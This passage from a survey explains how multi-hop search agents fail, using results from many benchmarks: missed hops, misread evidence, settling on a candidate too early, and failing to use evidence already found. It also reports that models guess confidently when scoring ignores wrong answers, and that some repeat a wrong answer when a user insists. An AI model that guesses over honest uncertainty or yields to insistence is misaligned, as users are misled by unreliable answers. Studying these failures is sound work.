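| F3 | The agent doesn't connect evidence from different sources | 13 |
| F4 | The agent misreads a table, list or database | 59 |
| F5 | The agent picks the wrong source or candidate from its results | 6 |
| F6 | The agent doesn't recognize a rare name, alias or spelling | 8 |
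| F7 | The agent's candidate doesn't meet every condition | 21 |
| F8 | The agent makes a mistake in counting, ordering or dates | 13 |

These counts are a poor guide to how often agents fail in each way, because Claude chose which failure to aim for. They mostly reflect which failures it could reliably provoke. It is easy to make an agent misread a table by asking for one obscure value from a long page. A bad first search is harder to provoke, so its count of one doesn't mean that agents rarely begin with a bad search. In the hand-written questions, Lee and colleagues found that many errors came after the agent had retrieved something relevant.

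One run by K-EXAONE, a Korean open model, went wrong partway through its search. The question starts with an emoticon giveaway on KakaoTalk, a messaging app. The agent has to identify the character the question refers to, find its creator, and then look up the creator's YouTube channel.

The first search returned the giveaway and a plausible list of its characters. The agent should then have identified the character it needed, the smaller of two animals, but it skipped that hop and went straight to looking for a creator. Its later searches couldn't make up for the omission. The next queries contained misspelled character names, garbled versions of a creator's name and unrelated YouTube terms. The agent eventually found a possible creator and a date for a channel, but it couldn't connect either to the giveaway.

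### Accuracy as chains get longer

Skipping a hop is especially harmful when each query depends on the previous answer. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FinHopper* with 200 questions about stocks, funds and economic data. For a two-hop question, an agent might have to find which of five companies had the highest cash flow in a given quarter, and then when that company published its annual report.

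A correct final answer scores 1. Otherwise, the score is half the fraction of steps the agent got right, so an agent that gets three of six steps right but the final answer wrong scores 0.25. The table gives average scores as percentages for human experts and three models in thinking mode, all searching the web.

| Hops | Questions | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
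| 1 | 50 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 67.2 | 86.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 90.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 72.3 |
| 3 | 39 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 61.1 | 65.7 |
| 4 | 21 | 73.4 | 63.5 | 53.2 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 19 | 65.9 | 54.1 | 48.2 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 21 | 64.4 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 9.3 |

Wu and colleagues report a best model score of 31.1% at six hops, but Kimi K2 scored higher in their results. The ranking of models at the higher hop counts is uncertain because each count has only about 20 questions.

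A constant rate of independent errors can't explain how steeply DeepSeek-V3.2's score drops on longer chains. If it got each hop right 86.3% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete about 55% of four-hop chains and 48% of five-hop chains. It scored 34.8% and 10.7%, even with partial credit. The experts, by contrast, stayed fairly close to what the same formula predicts from their one-hop score.

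Wu and colleagues think the cause is planning and keeping track of earlier results. They labeled the first major error in a fifth of the failed runs at each difficulty level. Bad planning accounted for 38%, misuse of tools for 31%, invented information for 17%, and misreading of results for 14%. Planning and tool use were also the two largest causes in LocalSearchBench, but there tool use came first. However, the example runs in Wu and colleagues' paper include calls to a financial database, although the tested models were supposed to have only public web search. The tool-misuse share may therefore not apply to ordinary search agents.

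Labels like these also depend on judgment. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that reading a trajectory can't show whether a suspicious hop caused the wrong answer, because the agent might have failed anyway. Instead, it proposes planting an error at a chosen hop and observing what follows.

Letting models think before acting helped on the long chains. Across the ten pairs of models that Wu and colleagues compared, thinking raised scores by an average of about half a point on one-hop questions and four and a half points on six-hop questions. The thinking model scored higher in all ten pairs at six hops, but no model came close to the experts.

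### Splitting the question wrongly

It is hard to tell from a final score which hop an agent got wrong, and the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that few evaluations check individual steps. Similar scores can also have different causes. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored within one point of each other on AgentHop, although Opus retrieved more of the evidence and Sonnet was better at combining it.

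You, Yu and Zhang (2026) built the 1,305 questions in *AgenticRAGTracer* from Wikipedia by joining single facts into two-hop questions, then extending those to three and four hops. Each long question therefore has shorter versions, which makes it easier for researchers to separate the hops and check how far along the chain a model gets.

GPT-5 matched the reference answer exactly on 48.4% of two-hop chains, 33.3% of three-hop chains and 22.6% of four-hop chains. An LLM judge, which accepts other wordings, passed 39.3% of GPT-5's four-hop answers.

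On average, GPT-5 got 2.40 hops into the four-hop chains, and GPT-4o got 1.02. These averages seem to include fully solved questions, which count as four. Excluding those questions, GPT-5 averaged between 1.4 and 1.9 hops, depending on the grading rule, and GPT-4o averaged less than one. GPT-5 therefore tended to fail at the second or third hop, and GPT-4o at the first or second. Each model answered the shorter questions separately, so the measure shows which parts of the chain a model can solve but not where its four-hop run failed.

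You et al. also read the failed trajectories and traced most failures to a bad plan. Their example question describes a kicker who made a 27-yard field goal for the 2009 UCLA football team and, years later, beat a professional team with the sixth game-winning kick of his career. It asks which trading area has the professional team's home city at its core.

The correct plan is to identify the kicker from the UCLA game, then find the team he beat with his sixth career game-winner. The model instead put "sixth career game-winner" into its first search, as though it described the UCLA game. That left nothing to identify the professional team, so the model planned to look for the first team he faced, a condition it had made up. The remaining steps, from team to city to trading area, were sensible but started from the wrong team.

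This kind of error comes from the model, since no search engine could have corrected the plan. A model can recover by changing its plan when a result doesn't fit, but You and colleagues found that most models kept their first plan. GPT-5 averaged 4.5 steps on the four-hop chains it solved and 8.3 on those it didn't. Other models stopped early, and five of the 13 took fewer steps when they were wrong.

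Another weakness of GPT-4o was that it usually requested only one or two documents per search, while GPT-5 requested three to five. You et al. attribute GPT-4o's low scores to this. It can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-3 requested nearly five documents per search and, like GPT-4o, matched only 4.8% of the four-hop answers.

### Searches that leave something out

Even with a reasonable plan, an agent may not run all the searches it needs. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal et al., ICLR 2026) measured this for four deep-research systems. Its benchmark, LiveDRBench, has 100 tasks, such as identifying a material from its measured properties or listing every animated film that meets certain criteria. For each task, the necessary queries are the smallest set of searches that would find all the requested information.

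| System | Necessary queries covered | Dependent queries | Independent queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 66.0% | 34 | 64 |
| DeepResearcher (open) | 53.4% | 5 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 52.0% | 15 | 25 |
| Gemini | 46.8% | 39 | 24 |

A dependent query builds on an earlier result, while an independent query doesn't. Java and colleagues conclude that agents don't search broadly enough. OpenAI's system fits that view, since it ran the most independent queries and had the best coverage. But DeepResearcher covered more than Gemini's system with a fraction of the searches, so the content of the searches must matter as well as their number. Coverage is an imperfect measure because an agent may find the same fact by a route that isn't in the smallest set.

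An earlier version of the paper, from August 2025, compares the three commercial systems on 19 tasks about finding datasets. Perplexity's system consulted over 40 sources per task, about twice as many as OpenAI's, but had a lower F1 score, 0.41 compared with 0.55. Java and colleagues note that OpenAI's system pursued more lines of inquiry and revised them more often. Gemini's tended to stop early. Three systems are too few to establish that revising caused OpenAI's higher score.

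An agent can also run a search but leave out a condition, as in 11.7% of LocalSearchBench's failures. On a K-BrowseComp question about a K-pop group, a model searched separately for the group's competition history, its members' nationality and its albums. It applied the clues to different artists and never narrowed down a single list of candidates. It answered "Winner", a group that didn't meet the album condition. The correct answer was Ladies' Code, the only group that met all the conditions.

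Combining many clues in one query can also fail. A.X-4.0, another Korean model, had to identify a historical official from exam records, a post he held, a memorial academy and a clan he shared with a modern athlete. It put most of these clues into a single search, which returned several historical names. The model considered each name separately, never used the clue about the athlete, and answered that it didn't know.

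### Why the opening search matters

*Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to search for each clue while still taking the others into account. An agent chooses each action based on its history, so its first results influence everything it does afterwards. If the first search covers only some of the clues, the agent may follow a poor lead for many searches.

The method replaces only the agent's first search. The agent's own model starts by listing the clues in the question, 9.6 on average. For the invented question about *Salt Hours*, these would include the former cannery, the producer who trained as a veterinarian and the cellist who ran for parliament.

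A quick search on each clue finds three documents, and GPT-4.1 uses them to expand the clue with words that the collection contains. The program then searches with the clue, its expansion and the full question together. It merges the results for all the clues, about 2,500 documents, and a second model scores each document against the full question. The agent receives the five highest-scoring documents and then continues searching as usual.

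Hamidi Rad and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus with Hsu and colleagues' Pi-Serini harness. They kept its BM25 search tool and everything the agent could do after the opening.

| Model | Original opening | New opening | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 76.9% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.1% | 79.0% | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 90.5% | 7.4 |

For GPT-5.5, the new opening eliminated about 44% of the wrong answers. It accounted for about five cents of the total cost of roughly 55 cents per question. The agent's own searches increased only from 13.5 to 14.5 per question, so extra searching after the opening can't explain much of the gain.

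Besides splitting up the question, the opening uses GPT-4.1 to expand the clues and a separate model to rank the documents. The original harness used neither, so the gain is evidence for the combined changes. GPT-5.5's searches had already returned 94.4% of the documents containing answers, and the new opening raised this to 98.1%. The bigger change was that the agent looked at more of these documents, so the gain didn't come mainly from finding ones it would otherwise have missed. Of the 79 questions it still got wrong, only three failed because no search had returned a document with the answer.

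The opening made almost no difference on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles. In a sample of 200 questions, GPT-5.5 answered one more correctly and GPT-5.4-mini answered two more. The questions usually name the people, events or publications involved, so an ordinary first search can already use those names.

### Settling on a candidate too early

An agent can start a search well and still settle on an answer too soon. One K-BrowseComp question requires the agent to identify a television drama and then find a song from its soundtrack. A model started with the clues about the soundtrack and lyrics and settled on the drama *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*. It then searched within that drama's soundtrack and answered "Trapped Heart", which is a real song but comes from the wrong drama.

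In another case, the agent had to identify a company, then one of its brands, and finally a product that had won an award at a health-and-beauty store. The agent started with the store's award winners. Several belonged to the cosmetics company CLIO, so it collected CLIO products without checking that this was the right company. The correct product came from a different brand, Abib.

Starting near the end of a chain can be reasonable. If the store had only three award winners, checking each one would be quicker than searching for the company. The agent's mistake was treating a promising candidate as confirmed. From then on, each search returned more material about CLIO, which made the choice look better supported than it was.

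This failure also comes from the model, although a search engine that ranks popular pages first can make it more likely. Checking every condition before answering can help, as it did on LoHoSearch. But a check can only reject a bad candidate, and the agent still needs enough budget left to find another.

### Pages the agent can't reach

Sometimes the agent looks in the right place but its tools can't get the information. The evidence may appear only after someone fills in a form, or it may be in a database that search engines don't index. In these cases the tools' limitations cause the failure, unless the same information is available elsewhere and the agent doesn't look for it.

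Claude classified 14 of the 100 synthetic questions in K-BrowseComp as failures to access the evidence. Real users probably have this problem more often than it occurs in the hand-written questions, because the question writers had to avoid pages behind logins or paywalls and anything that required opening a PDF, spreadsheet or image. The problem doesn't occur in BrowseComp-Plus, since its collection contains every evidence document. A better opening search may therefore help less on the live web, where some evidence is inaccessible, than it does on BrowseComp-Plus.

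Changing the search service or allowing more searches might seem the obvious remedy. Lee and colleagues tried both on 100 K-BrowseComp questions, 80 of them hand-written:

| Model | Perplexity, 10 searches | Perplexity, 20 searches | Exa, 10 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 29% | 28% | 17% |
| K-EXAONE | 12% | 16% | 15% |

Doubling the budget made little difference to Gemma and may have helped K-EXAONE slightly. Switching to Exa hurt Gemma badly, but K-EXAONE did no worse with it. The team didn't run this test on GPT-5.5, which might make better use of a larger budget.

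*Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) also found that extra rounds of searching did not help a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 *HotpotQA* questions. This setting was easier because each question came with a small set of paragraphs that included the relevant ones, so the first search would often have found them.

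## Failures in using evidence already found

An agent can open the right page and still give the wrong answer. In the lighthouse example, it might read that Marta Lind designed the tower in 1912 and died in 1934, then answer "1912". More searching wouldn't help, because the agent already has the evidence.

On some tests, strong agents now fail mostly after they have found the evidence. When Hamidi Rad and colleagues tested a better opening search, for example, nearly all of GPT-5.5's remaining errors came after a search had returned a document containing the answer. The agent may have seen only a snippet, misread the passage or preferred another candidate answer. To separate these causes, researchers have to track or control which evidence reaches the model.

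### Three ways to ask about a father

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 questions worded without hints that help with the search. Song, Liu and colleagues object that most multi-hop questions contain such hints. Their example concerns Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer whose father is Graham Cornes.

| Form | Question | What the agent has to do |
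|---|---|---|
| Path hint | "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" | Look up the brother, the stepmother and the husband in turn |
| Attribute hint | Which former footballer presents radio on 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? | Find the one person who fits every clue |
| No hint | "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" | Work out which facts would settle the question, find them and combine them |

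*HotpotQA* questions contain path hints, and BrowseComp questions contain attribute hints. A question without hints, such as who Kane's father is, sounds most like something a person would ask. But it normally takes only one hop because the answer is on Wikipedia, so Song and colleagues changed Wikipedia.

### A Wikipedia that hides the next name

Their program starts with a simple question about one Wikipedia page whose answer has a page of its own. It removes the direct link between the two pages and looks for the shortest remaining chain of links. For Kane Cornes, the chain is

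Kane → Chad (his brother) → Nicole (Chad's stepmother) → Graham (Nicole's husband).

The program then masks the names along the chain. If vᵢ is the entity at position i, the rule is

the agent can discover vᵢ ⇔ the agent has visited the page of vᵢ₋₁.

An agent must open Kane's page to learn about Chad, Chad's page to learn about Nicole, and Nicole's page to learn about Graham. Searching for Kane's father directly should reveal nothing.

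Most chains of links are irrelevant to the question. Two relatives might also be connected through a university, for instance, which says nothing about who is whose father. A language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, therefore runs three checks on each chain. Let M be the model, q the question, a the answer and E the set of evidence sentences, one for each hop. The program keeps the question only if

M(q) ≠ a,

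M(q, E) = a, and

M(q, E without eᵢ) ≠ a for every sentence eᵢ.

A question passes only if the model fails to answer it from memory, succeeds with all the evidence, and fails again whenever one sentence is missing. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 questions that had passed these automatic checks and kept 200. They rejected the rest mostly because the chain didn't address the question, skipped a logical step or had a hint in the wording. In the final set, 55% of the questions have two hops and 31% have three.

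The third check is strong in principle. *REALHOP* (2026), which tests whether models can still answer when the evidence for a hop is removed, found that marking the hops or adding misleading passages doesn't guarantee that a model needs the intended evidence. WebDetective tests by removal, but with only one model, so another model that already knows about Nicole Cornes could still skip a hop.

### Having the evidence and using it

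WebDetective's main innovation is to score whether an agent had the evidence separately from whether it answered correctly. For each hop i, let kᵢ be 1 if the agent visited the page with the evidence. If it didn't, the researchers ask the underlying model to complete a sentence such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___", and set kᵢ to 1 if it can. The agent has sufficient knowledge when

k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ = 1,

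so that one missing fact is enough to fail. An agent that took a different route also qualifies if an LLM judge can answer the question from the pages it visited.

Song and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2025, with up to 40 tool calls and a 32,000-token context window. GPT-5 had enough knowledge to answer 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly.

Subtracting one figure from the other understates the problem, because some of the correct answers came from runs without sufficient knowledge. The published scores allow a closer count. The benchmark's measure of how well an agent uses its knowledge is an F1 score, which works out to

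F = 2c / (S + A),

where S is the number of questions with sufficient knowledge, A the number the agent attempted, and c the number it got right with sufficient knowledge. For GPT-5, S is 158, F is 0.4958, and its refusal score implies that A is 197. That makes c equal to 88. GPT-5 therefore failed on 70 questions for which it had everything it needed, more than a third of the benchmark.

The same calculation gives the last two columns for other models:

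| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Right overall | Right with sufficient knowledge | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 56% | 31% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% | 57% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 44.5% | 51% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 72.5% | 21.5% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 24.0% | 34% | 22% |

Qwen3-235B is the clearest example of why it helps to separate finding evidence from using it. It had enough knowledge to answer almost as often as Grok-4, but with that knowledge it was right half as often, so a better search engine would help it little.

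The sufficiency test evidently misses many ways of knowing the answer. An agent that lacks a necessary fact should rarely be right, yet the last column shows that o3-Pro was right half the time in cases classed as missing one. It may have guessed well or remembered the answer from another source.

It may also give the model too much credit, because a prompt about Kane's brother points to the brother, a hint that is missing from the full question. A model can recall the fact when prompted but fail to identify it as relevant. That is more a failure to find the steps to the answer than a failure to combine evidence. Even when the steps are clear, knowing the answer to each one doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. *Omanic* (2026) grouped multi-hop questions by how many of their single-hop parts the models got wrong. When the models got every part right, they answered only about 60% of the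 full questions correctly if asked for an answer without written reasoning.

Song and colleagues tried to find out why models fail to answer correctly after finding the facts. They gave each model the relevant pages it had visited, without the rest of its search. If the model still failed, they called the failure forgetting, because it had not supplied the remaining facts from memory. If it succeeded after failing in its original run, they concluded that the irrelevant material from the search had misled it.

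Forgetting was more common on average, by about ten percentage points, and the paper calls it the main bottleneck. But the strongest models were led astray more often than they forgot. GPT-5 was led astray on 32.9% of the questions for which it had sufficient knowledge and forgot on 17.7%. (The paper defines these rates as shares of failures, but they would then have to add up to 100%.) By that count, GPT-5 could have answered 52 of its 70 failed questions from the relevant pages alone. In the trajectories, agents filled their limited context with duplicates by searching again for people they had already found, or by going back to Kane's page after reading Chad's.

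The generation score makes the models look worse than they are. It is the average of a model's scores for using knowledge and for refusing when knowledge is insufficient, multiplied by the share of questions with sufficient knowledge. GPT-5 got 23.2%, which Song and colleagues contrast with its 79% for knowledge. But if GPT-5 had correctly answered all 158 questions for which it had sufficient knowledge and never refused a question, it would have scored only about 35%.

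### Whether masking makes the task artificial

Song and colleagues report that some agents looking for Kane Cornes's father found his brother Chad, then declared the information unavailable without opening Chad's page. This is a poor way to search, but it matters less on the ordinary web, where another source usually gives the answer. Nobody there needs to go through Kane's brother and his brother's stepmother to find his father, and an agent that finds no father on Kane's page has reason to think the page is incomplete.

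The chain also assumes that Nicole's husband is Kane's father, which is true only if Kane and Chad have the same father and Nicole is still married to him. A careful agent might hesitate to conclude this, and the benchmark would count that as a failure.

The masking also seems incomplete. One question asks which compilation album contains a song by the band Belle and Sebastian. The intended route goes through a single, but Song and colleagues say an agent could instead find the album in the band's discography. Under the strict rule, that page shouldn't reveal the album.

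Still, people have to combine scattered facts when no document states the answer, for example when investigating a case or searching a company's internal files. Masking imitates this and lets researchers know what the agent has seen, which they can't know on the live web. WebDetective is therefore better for diagnosing how an agent fails than for predicting how often it will fail for users.

### EvidenceLoop

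Song and colleagues also built a harness, EvidenceLoop, to address these failures. Three agents search in parallel for up to three rounds. After each round, other agents extract the useful findings and merge them into a shared summary. Each finding has a number that links to the stored full text, so an agent can work from the summary and reopen the original when it needs detail.

An agent that proposes an answer must break it into separate claims and cite the evidence for each by number. For Kane Cornes, one claim would be that Chad is his brother. A checking agent reads the stored text and decides whether it supports each claim and whether the claims together answer the question. If either check fails, the checking agent explains what is missing and the search continues.

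With DeepSeek-R1 as the model, EvidenceLoop raised accuracy from 20.0% to 25.0%. The share of questions for which the model had sufficient knowledge stayed at 61.5%, so the gain came from better use of that knowledge. The gain amounts to only ten questions and could be chance, but accuracy also rose by 8.0 points with a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and by 4.5 points with GLM-4.5-Air.

It is less clear which part of the harness helped. With the later DeepSeek-R1, the harness raised the score for using knowledge from 16.4% to 25.0%. The score was still 24.4% without the evidence store and 23.5% without the checks. Much of the benefit may come from running several agents several times, which the single-agent baseline couldn't do.

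### Replaying a model's own wrong answers

A model can also fail to use evidence because it has already committed to a different answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this with four open models on BrowseComp-Plus in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They first asked each model every question without search and recorded its wrong answers. They then asked again with the model's wrong answer in the conversation.

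In the main experiment, the models had no search tool. The team supplied passages and varied both their content and how the earlier answer was presented. The passages could be missing, on topic but uninformative, partly relevant, or complete (containing the text of the correct answer). The earlier answer could appear as a hesitant guess by the assistant, as a confident statement ("The answer is…"), or as a claim by a user who was certain and asked for confirmation. Combining these options across 709 questions gave 26,665 test conditions.

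Because the passages were identical with and without the earlier answer, any difference in accuracy comes from the conversation. With complete evidence, the models scored as follows:

| Model | No earlier answer | Confident earlier answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |

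A confident earlier answer lowered Nemotron's score by 16.1 points (before rounding) but hardly affected the other models. When the user insisted, Nemotron mostly repeated the wrong answer, while gpt-oss more often declined to answer. The version where the user insists changes the speaker, wording and request at once, so we can't tell which change mattered.

In the column without an earlier answer, three of the four models were right at least 93% of the time when they received a few thousand words of selected text. These three models can use evidence well when someone else has selected it.

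Pagadala and colleagues then let Nemotron and Qwen3.5 search, and intervened at successive points in the run. In one version they put a page containing the answer first in the agent's first list of results. This rules out a failure to find the page, but the agent still has to open it. In another version they placed the decisive passage directly in the model's context, which leaves only reading, stopping and answering. Averaged over runs with and without the wrong answer, accuracy changed as follows compared with unaided search:

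| Intervention | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right page listed first | +10.0 points | +22.0 points |
| Decisive passage in context | +26.0 points | +57.1 points |

Even when the search results listed the page first, agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. In a separate comparison, returning 20 results per search instead of five turned up more of the right documents, but the agents opened no more of them, and accuracy rose by only half a point.

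The team also tested a neutral passage, because any text placed at the start of a run could change an agent's behavior. Compared with the neutral passage, the decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. These gains reflect the value of having the passage more than an agent's ability to abandon a mistake. With the decisive passage in context, Qwen3.5 answered 23 of 25 questions correctly when the wrong answer was left out and 21 when it was included.

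Nemotron gained less because it often failed to answer. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the passage from the start but kept searching until its 20 rounds ran out and returned nothing. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct.

The search results come from only 25 or 26 questions per model, and all four models are small enough to run on a research group's own hardware, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the strongest agents. The grading also needs care. In a side experiment with a small model, every answer that the grading program rejected was right. The model had added a source marker, as instructed, and the program treated the marker as part of the answer. This error made a wrong hint seem to reduce the model's correct answers from 154 in 400 to none.

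### Recall and conversion in AgentHop

AgentHop, the benchmark of questions about scientific papers, splits each score in two without changing what the agent sees. Recall is the share of questions for which the agent read at least one section of every paper that holds the answer. Conversion is the share of those questions that it then got right:

conversion = P(right answer | all the needed papers read).

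Park and colleagues tested 19 models from 2025 and 2026. The table covers questions that need two papers. It also includes a stricter form of recall, which requires the agent to read, in each paper, a section that annotators marked as containing the evidence.

| Model | Read both papers | Read marked sections of both | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 65.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 63.9% | 85.5% |
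| GPT-5.4 | 64.3% | 45.4% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.1% | 34.8% | 86.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 46.3% | 50.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.3% | 33.4% | 46.5% |

Gemma and Kimi reach both papers about equally often, but Gemma answers correctly in far more of those runs. A developer would want to improve Gemma's searching and Kimi's handling of what it reads. Once they have found the evidence, Kimi and MiniMax are also much more likely to answer correctly when a question needs only one paper, so they seem to have trouble combining two sources.

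Training can make a model better at using evidence but worse at finding it. From version 3.5 to 3.6 of a small Qwen model, conversion on two-paper questions rose from 45.0% to 65.7%, while recall fell from 47.2% to 30.2%. Overall accuracy rose by six points, so accuracy alone doesn't show the decline in searching.

Conversion still measures more than the use of evidence, because the questions are multiple choice with four options and the leading commercial models got between 49% and 73% right without any tools. GPT-5.4 read both papers and answered correctly on about 54% of the two-paper questions, but it read the marked sections on only 45%. It must therefore have answered at least 9% of these questions correctly by relying on memory, the answer options or other parts of the papers.

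Low conversion can also mean that the agent ran out of budget. Gemini 3 Flash converted 64.4%, but it hit the token limit before answering in more than a quarter of all its runs, and the benchmark counts those runs as wrong. Each model's conversion is also measured on a different set of questions, those on which its own search succeeded. When Park and colleagues compared models on the same questions, Gemini 3 Pro was clearly ahead, but they couldn't rank the middle models.

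### When search results conflict

In all these tests, the agent's evidence is reliable. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions for which a search returns a mix of correct and misleading pages, or only unhelpful ones. Six researchers spent eight months writing the questions. Many require several hops, and others require distinguishing similar events or noticing that a fact has changed.

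Seal-Hard has 254 questions, including the 111 in Seal-0. Five models, including GPT-4.1, failed each Seal-0 question in all of 10 to 15 attempts, so they score near zero on Seal-0 because of how the team chose the questions. GPT-5, which came out later, scored 43.2% on Seal-0 and 63.8% on Seal-Hard with search.

A model can answer less accurately with poor search results than with none. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of Seal-Hard questions correctly from memory but only 11.0% when the researchers pasted Google results into its prompt. Its score fell most on questions whose answers had settled before 2024, from 35.6% to 14.8%. The results helped a little on questions about 2025, whose answers it couldn't have known. The model apparently replaced correct answers from memory with wrong ones from misleading pages. However, it received the results in one batch and couldn't search again to resolve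 a conflict, as an agent could.

Pham and colleagues also gave models only the document that supports the answer. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0%, up from 20.5% when it had to search, and o3-mini scored 56.7%. Even with the right document, these models missed about half of the questions. Both scores are far below the 93% or more in the passage experiment on BrowseComp-Plus. The models tested on SealQA are older, and a SealQA document may only imply the answer, so the model might still have to count entries or interpret a chart.

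People also found the questions hard. Five researchers who had not written any of them averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 with Google and a 15-minute limit. When given five chosen pages, one of which was correct, they averaged 50.4%. The best individual reached 72%.

One might expect longer reasoning to help a model sort out conflicting pages. OpenAI's models have adjustable reasoning effort, and Pham and colleagues compared three settings on Seal-0:

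| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| o3 | 11.7% | 17.1% | 14.4% |

One suggestion is that long reasoning over noisy results can amplify irrelevant material, but the figures are too weak to establish this. Each question is worth 0.9 points, so o4-mini's decline from low to high reasoning effort is only two questions, and o3's decline from medium to high is three. GPT-5 scored best at high effort. The safer conclusion is that more reasoning didn't reliably make up for bad evidence.

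### Newer models

Researchers still use SealQA, and *Web$hell* (2026) included all of Seal-Hard in its tests in October 2026. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Complex information-seeking on Seal-0*, a table of results collected from papers, listed a top score of 56.2%, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 50.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 42.5%. In November, *Seer* (2026) raised the score of a 397-billion-parameter model from 31.5% to 40.5% by having other models predict and rate its possible next steps. Only the 56.2% and 50.0% scores are higher than GPT-5's 43.2%, though the systems used different search tools.

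Those tools may matter more than the model. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, ran one GPT-5.4 agent on 100 Seal-Hard questions with each of three commercial search services. It answered 25, 25 and 26 correctly, far below the 63.8% that the older GPT-5 scored with ChatGPT's own search. Differences in grading, or answers that have changed since 2025, could also explain part of the gap. The three services gave the agent different evidence, and it answered 44 of the questions correctly with at least one of them. Three attempts with any single service would also produce some of that gain, but the result suggests that the agent fails differently with each service despite the similar scores.

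*Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) shows the gap between finding and using evidence in more recent models. In its October 2026 test, agents answered multi-hop questions by exploring a knowledge graph. The better of two harnesses let them write code to search the graph and store intermediate results outside the context window. With it, GPT-6-Luna reached the entity it was looking for in 35 runs, up from 17 with the other harness, but gave only 19 right answers. Qwen3.8-27B reached it in 39 runs and gave 28 right answers. In at least 16 runs, therefore, GPT-6-Luna reached the entity but still gave a wrong answer.

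## Failures to stop, to refuse and to judge confidence

After each search, an agent can search again, give an answer, or report that it can't find one. Suppose an agent looking for *Salt Hours* has checked two of the three clues and is left with two albums. Another search might rule one out or return nothing useful. If the agent stops now, it can name one of the two or report that it couldn't identify the album.

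*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes when an agent should stop searching if it can also ask a person. The agent should search again as long as the chance of success, multiplied by what a success would save, exceeds the cost of the search. It should therefore stop after a certain number of failures, five in one of the paper's examples. The calculation is different on most benchmarks, because they penalize a wrong answer no more than a missing one.

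### Why guessing pays

In BrowseComp and most similar benchmarks, every question has an answer. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or none earns 0. If the agent's best candidate is right with probability p, its expected scores are

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

not answering: 0.

Guessing between the two albums earns half a point on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an honest "I don't know". *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) makes this scoring rule explicit for its 900 research questions. If a question has a single answer, a response that claims none exists is graded fully incorrect.

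Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that developers choose between models by accuracy and so end up favoring models that guess. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

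The usual remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L).

With L = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with L = 3, more than 75%. With L = 3, guessing between the two albums has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

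### How HopRefusalBench plants a defect

Penalties discourage bad guesses, but only unanswerable questions can test whether an agent notices that a question is flawed. MuSiQue made questions unanswerable by removing paragraphs. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 889 multi-hop questions that are themselves defective, so better searching can't produce an answer.

Each multi-hop question began as a single-hop question that an earlier dataset had marked as unanswerable. A program followed Wikipedia links to add one to four valid hops before the unanswerable hop, after it, or on both sides. A language model, instructed not to make the question answerable, then merged the hops into one question that names only the starting entity.

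| Defect | Questions | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop (root) | 216 | What is the most valuable team in the league of the team Bo Jackson currently plays for? | He retired in the 1990s |
| Middle hop | 231 | Which official language does the 2050 host of the competition that Eritrea first entered in Sydney have? | Nobody knows who will host the 2050 Olympics |
| Last hop | 442 | Which country will host the 2050 edition of the competition Cuba first entered in 1900? | The same, but no later hop depends on it |

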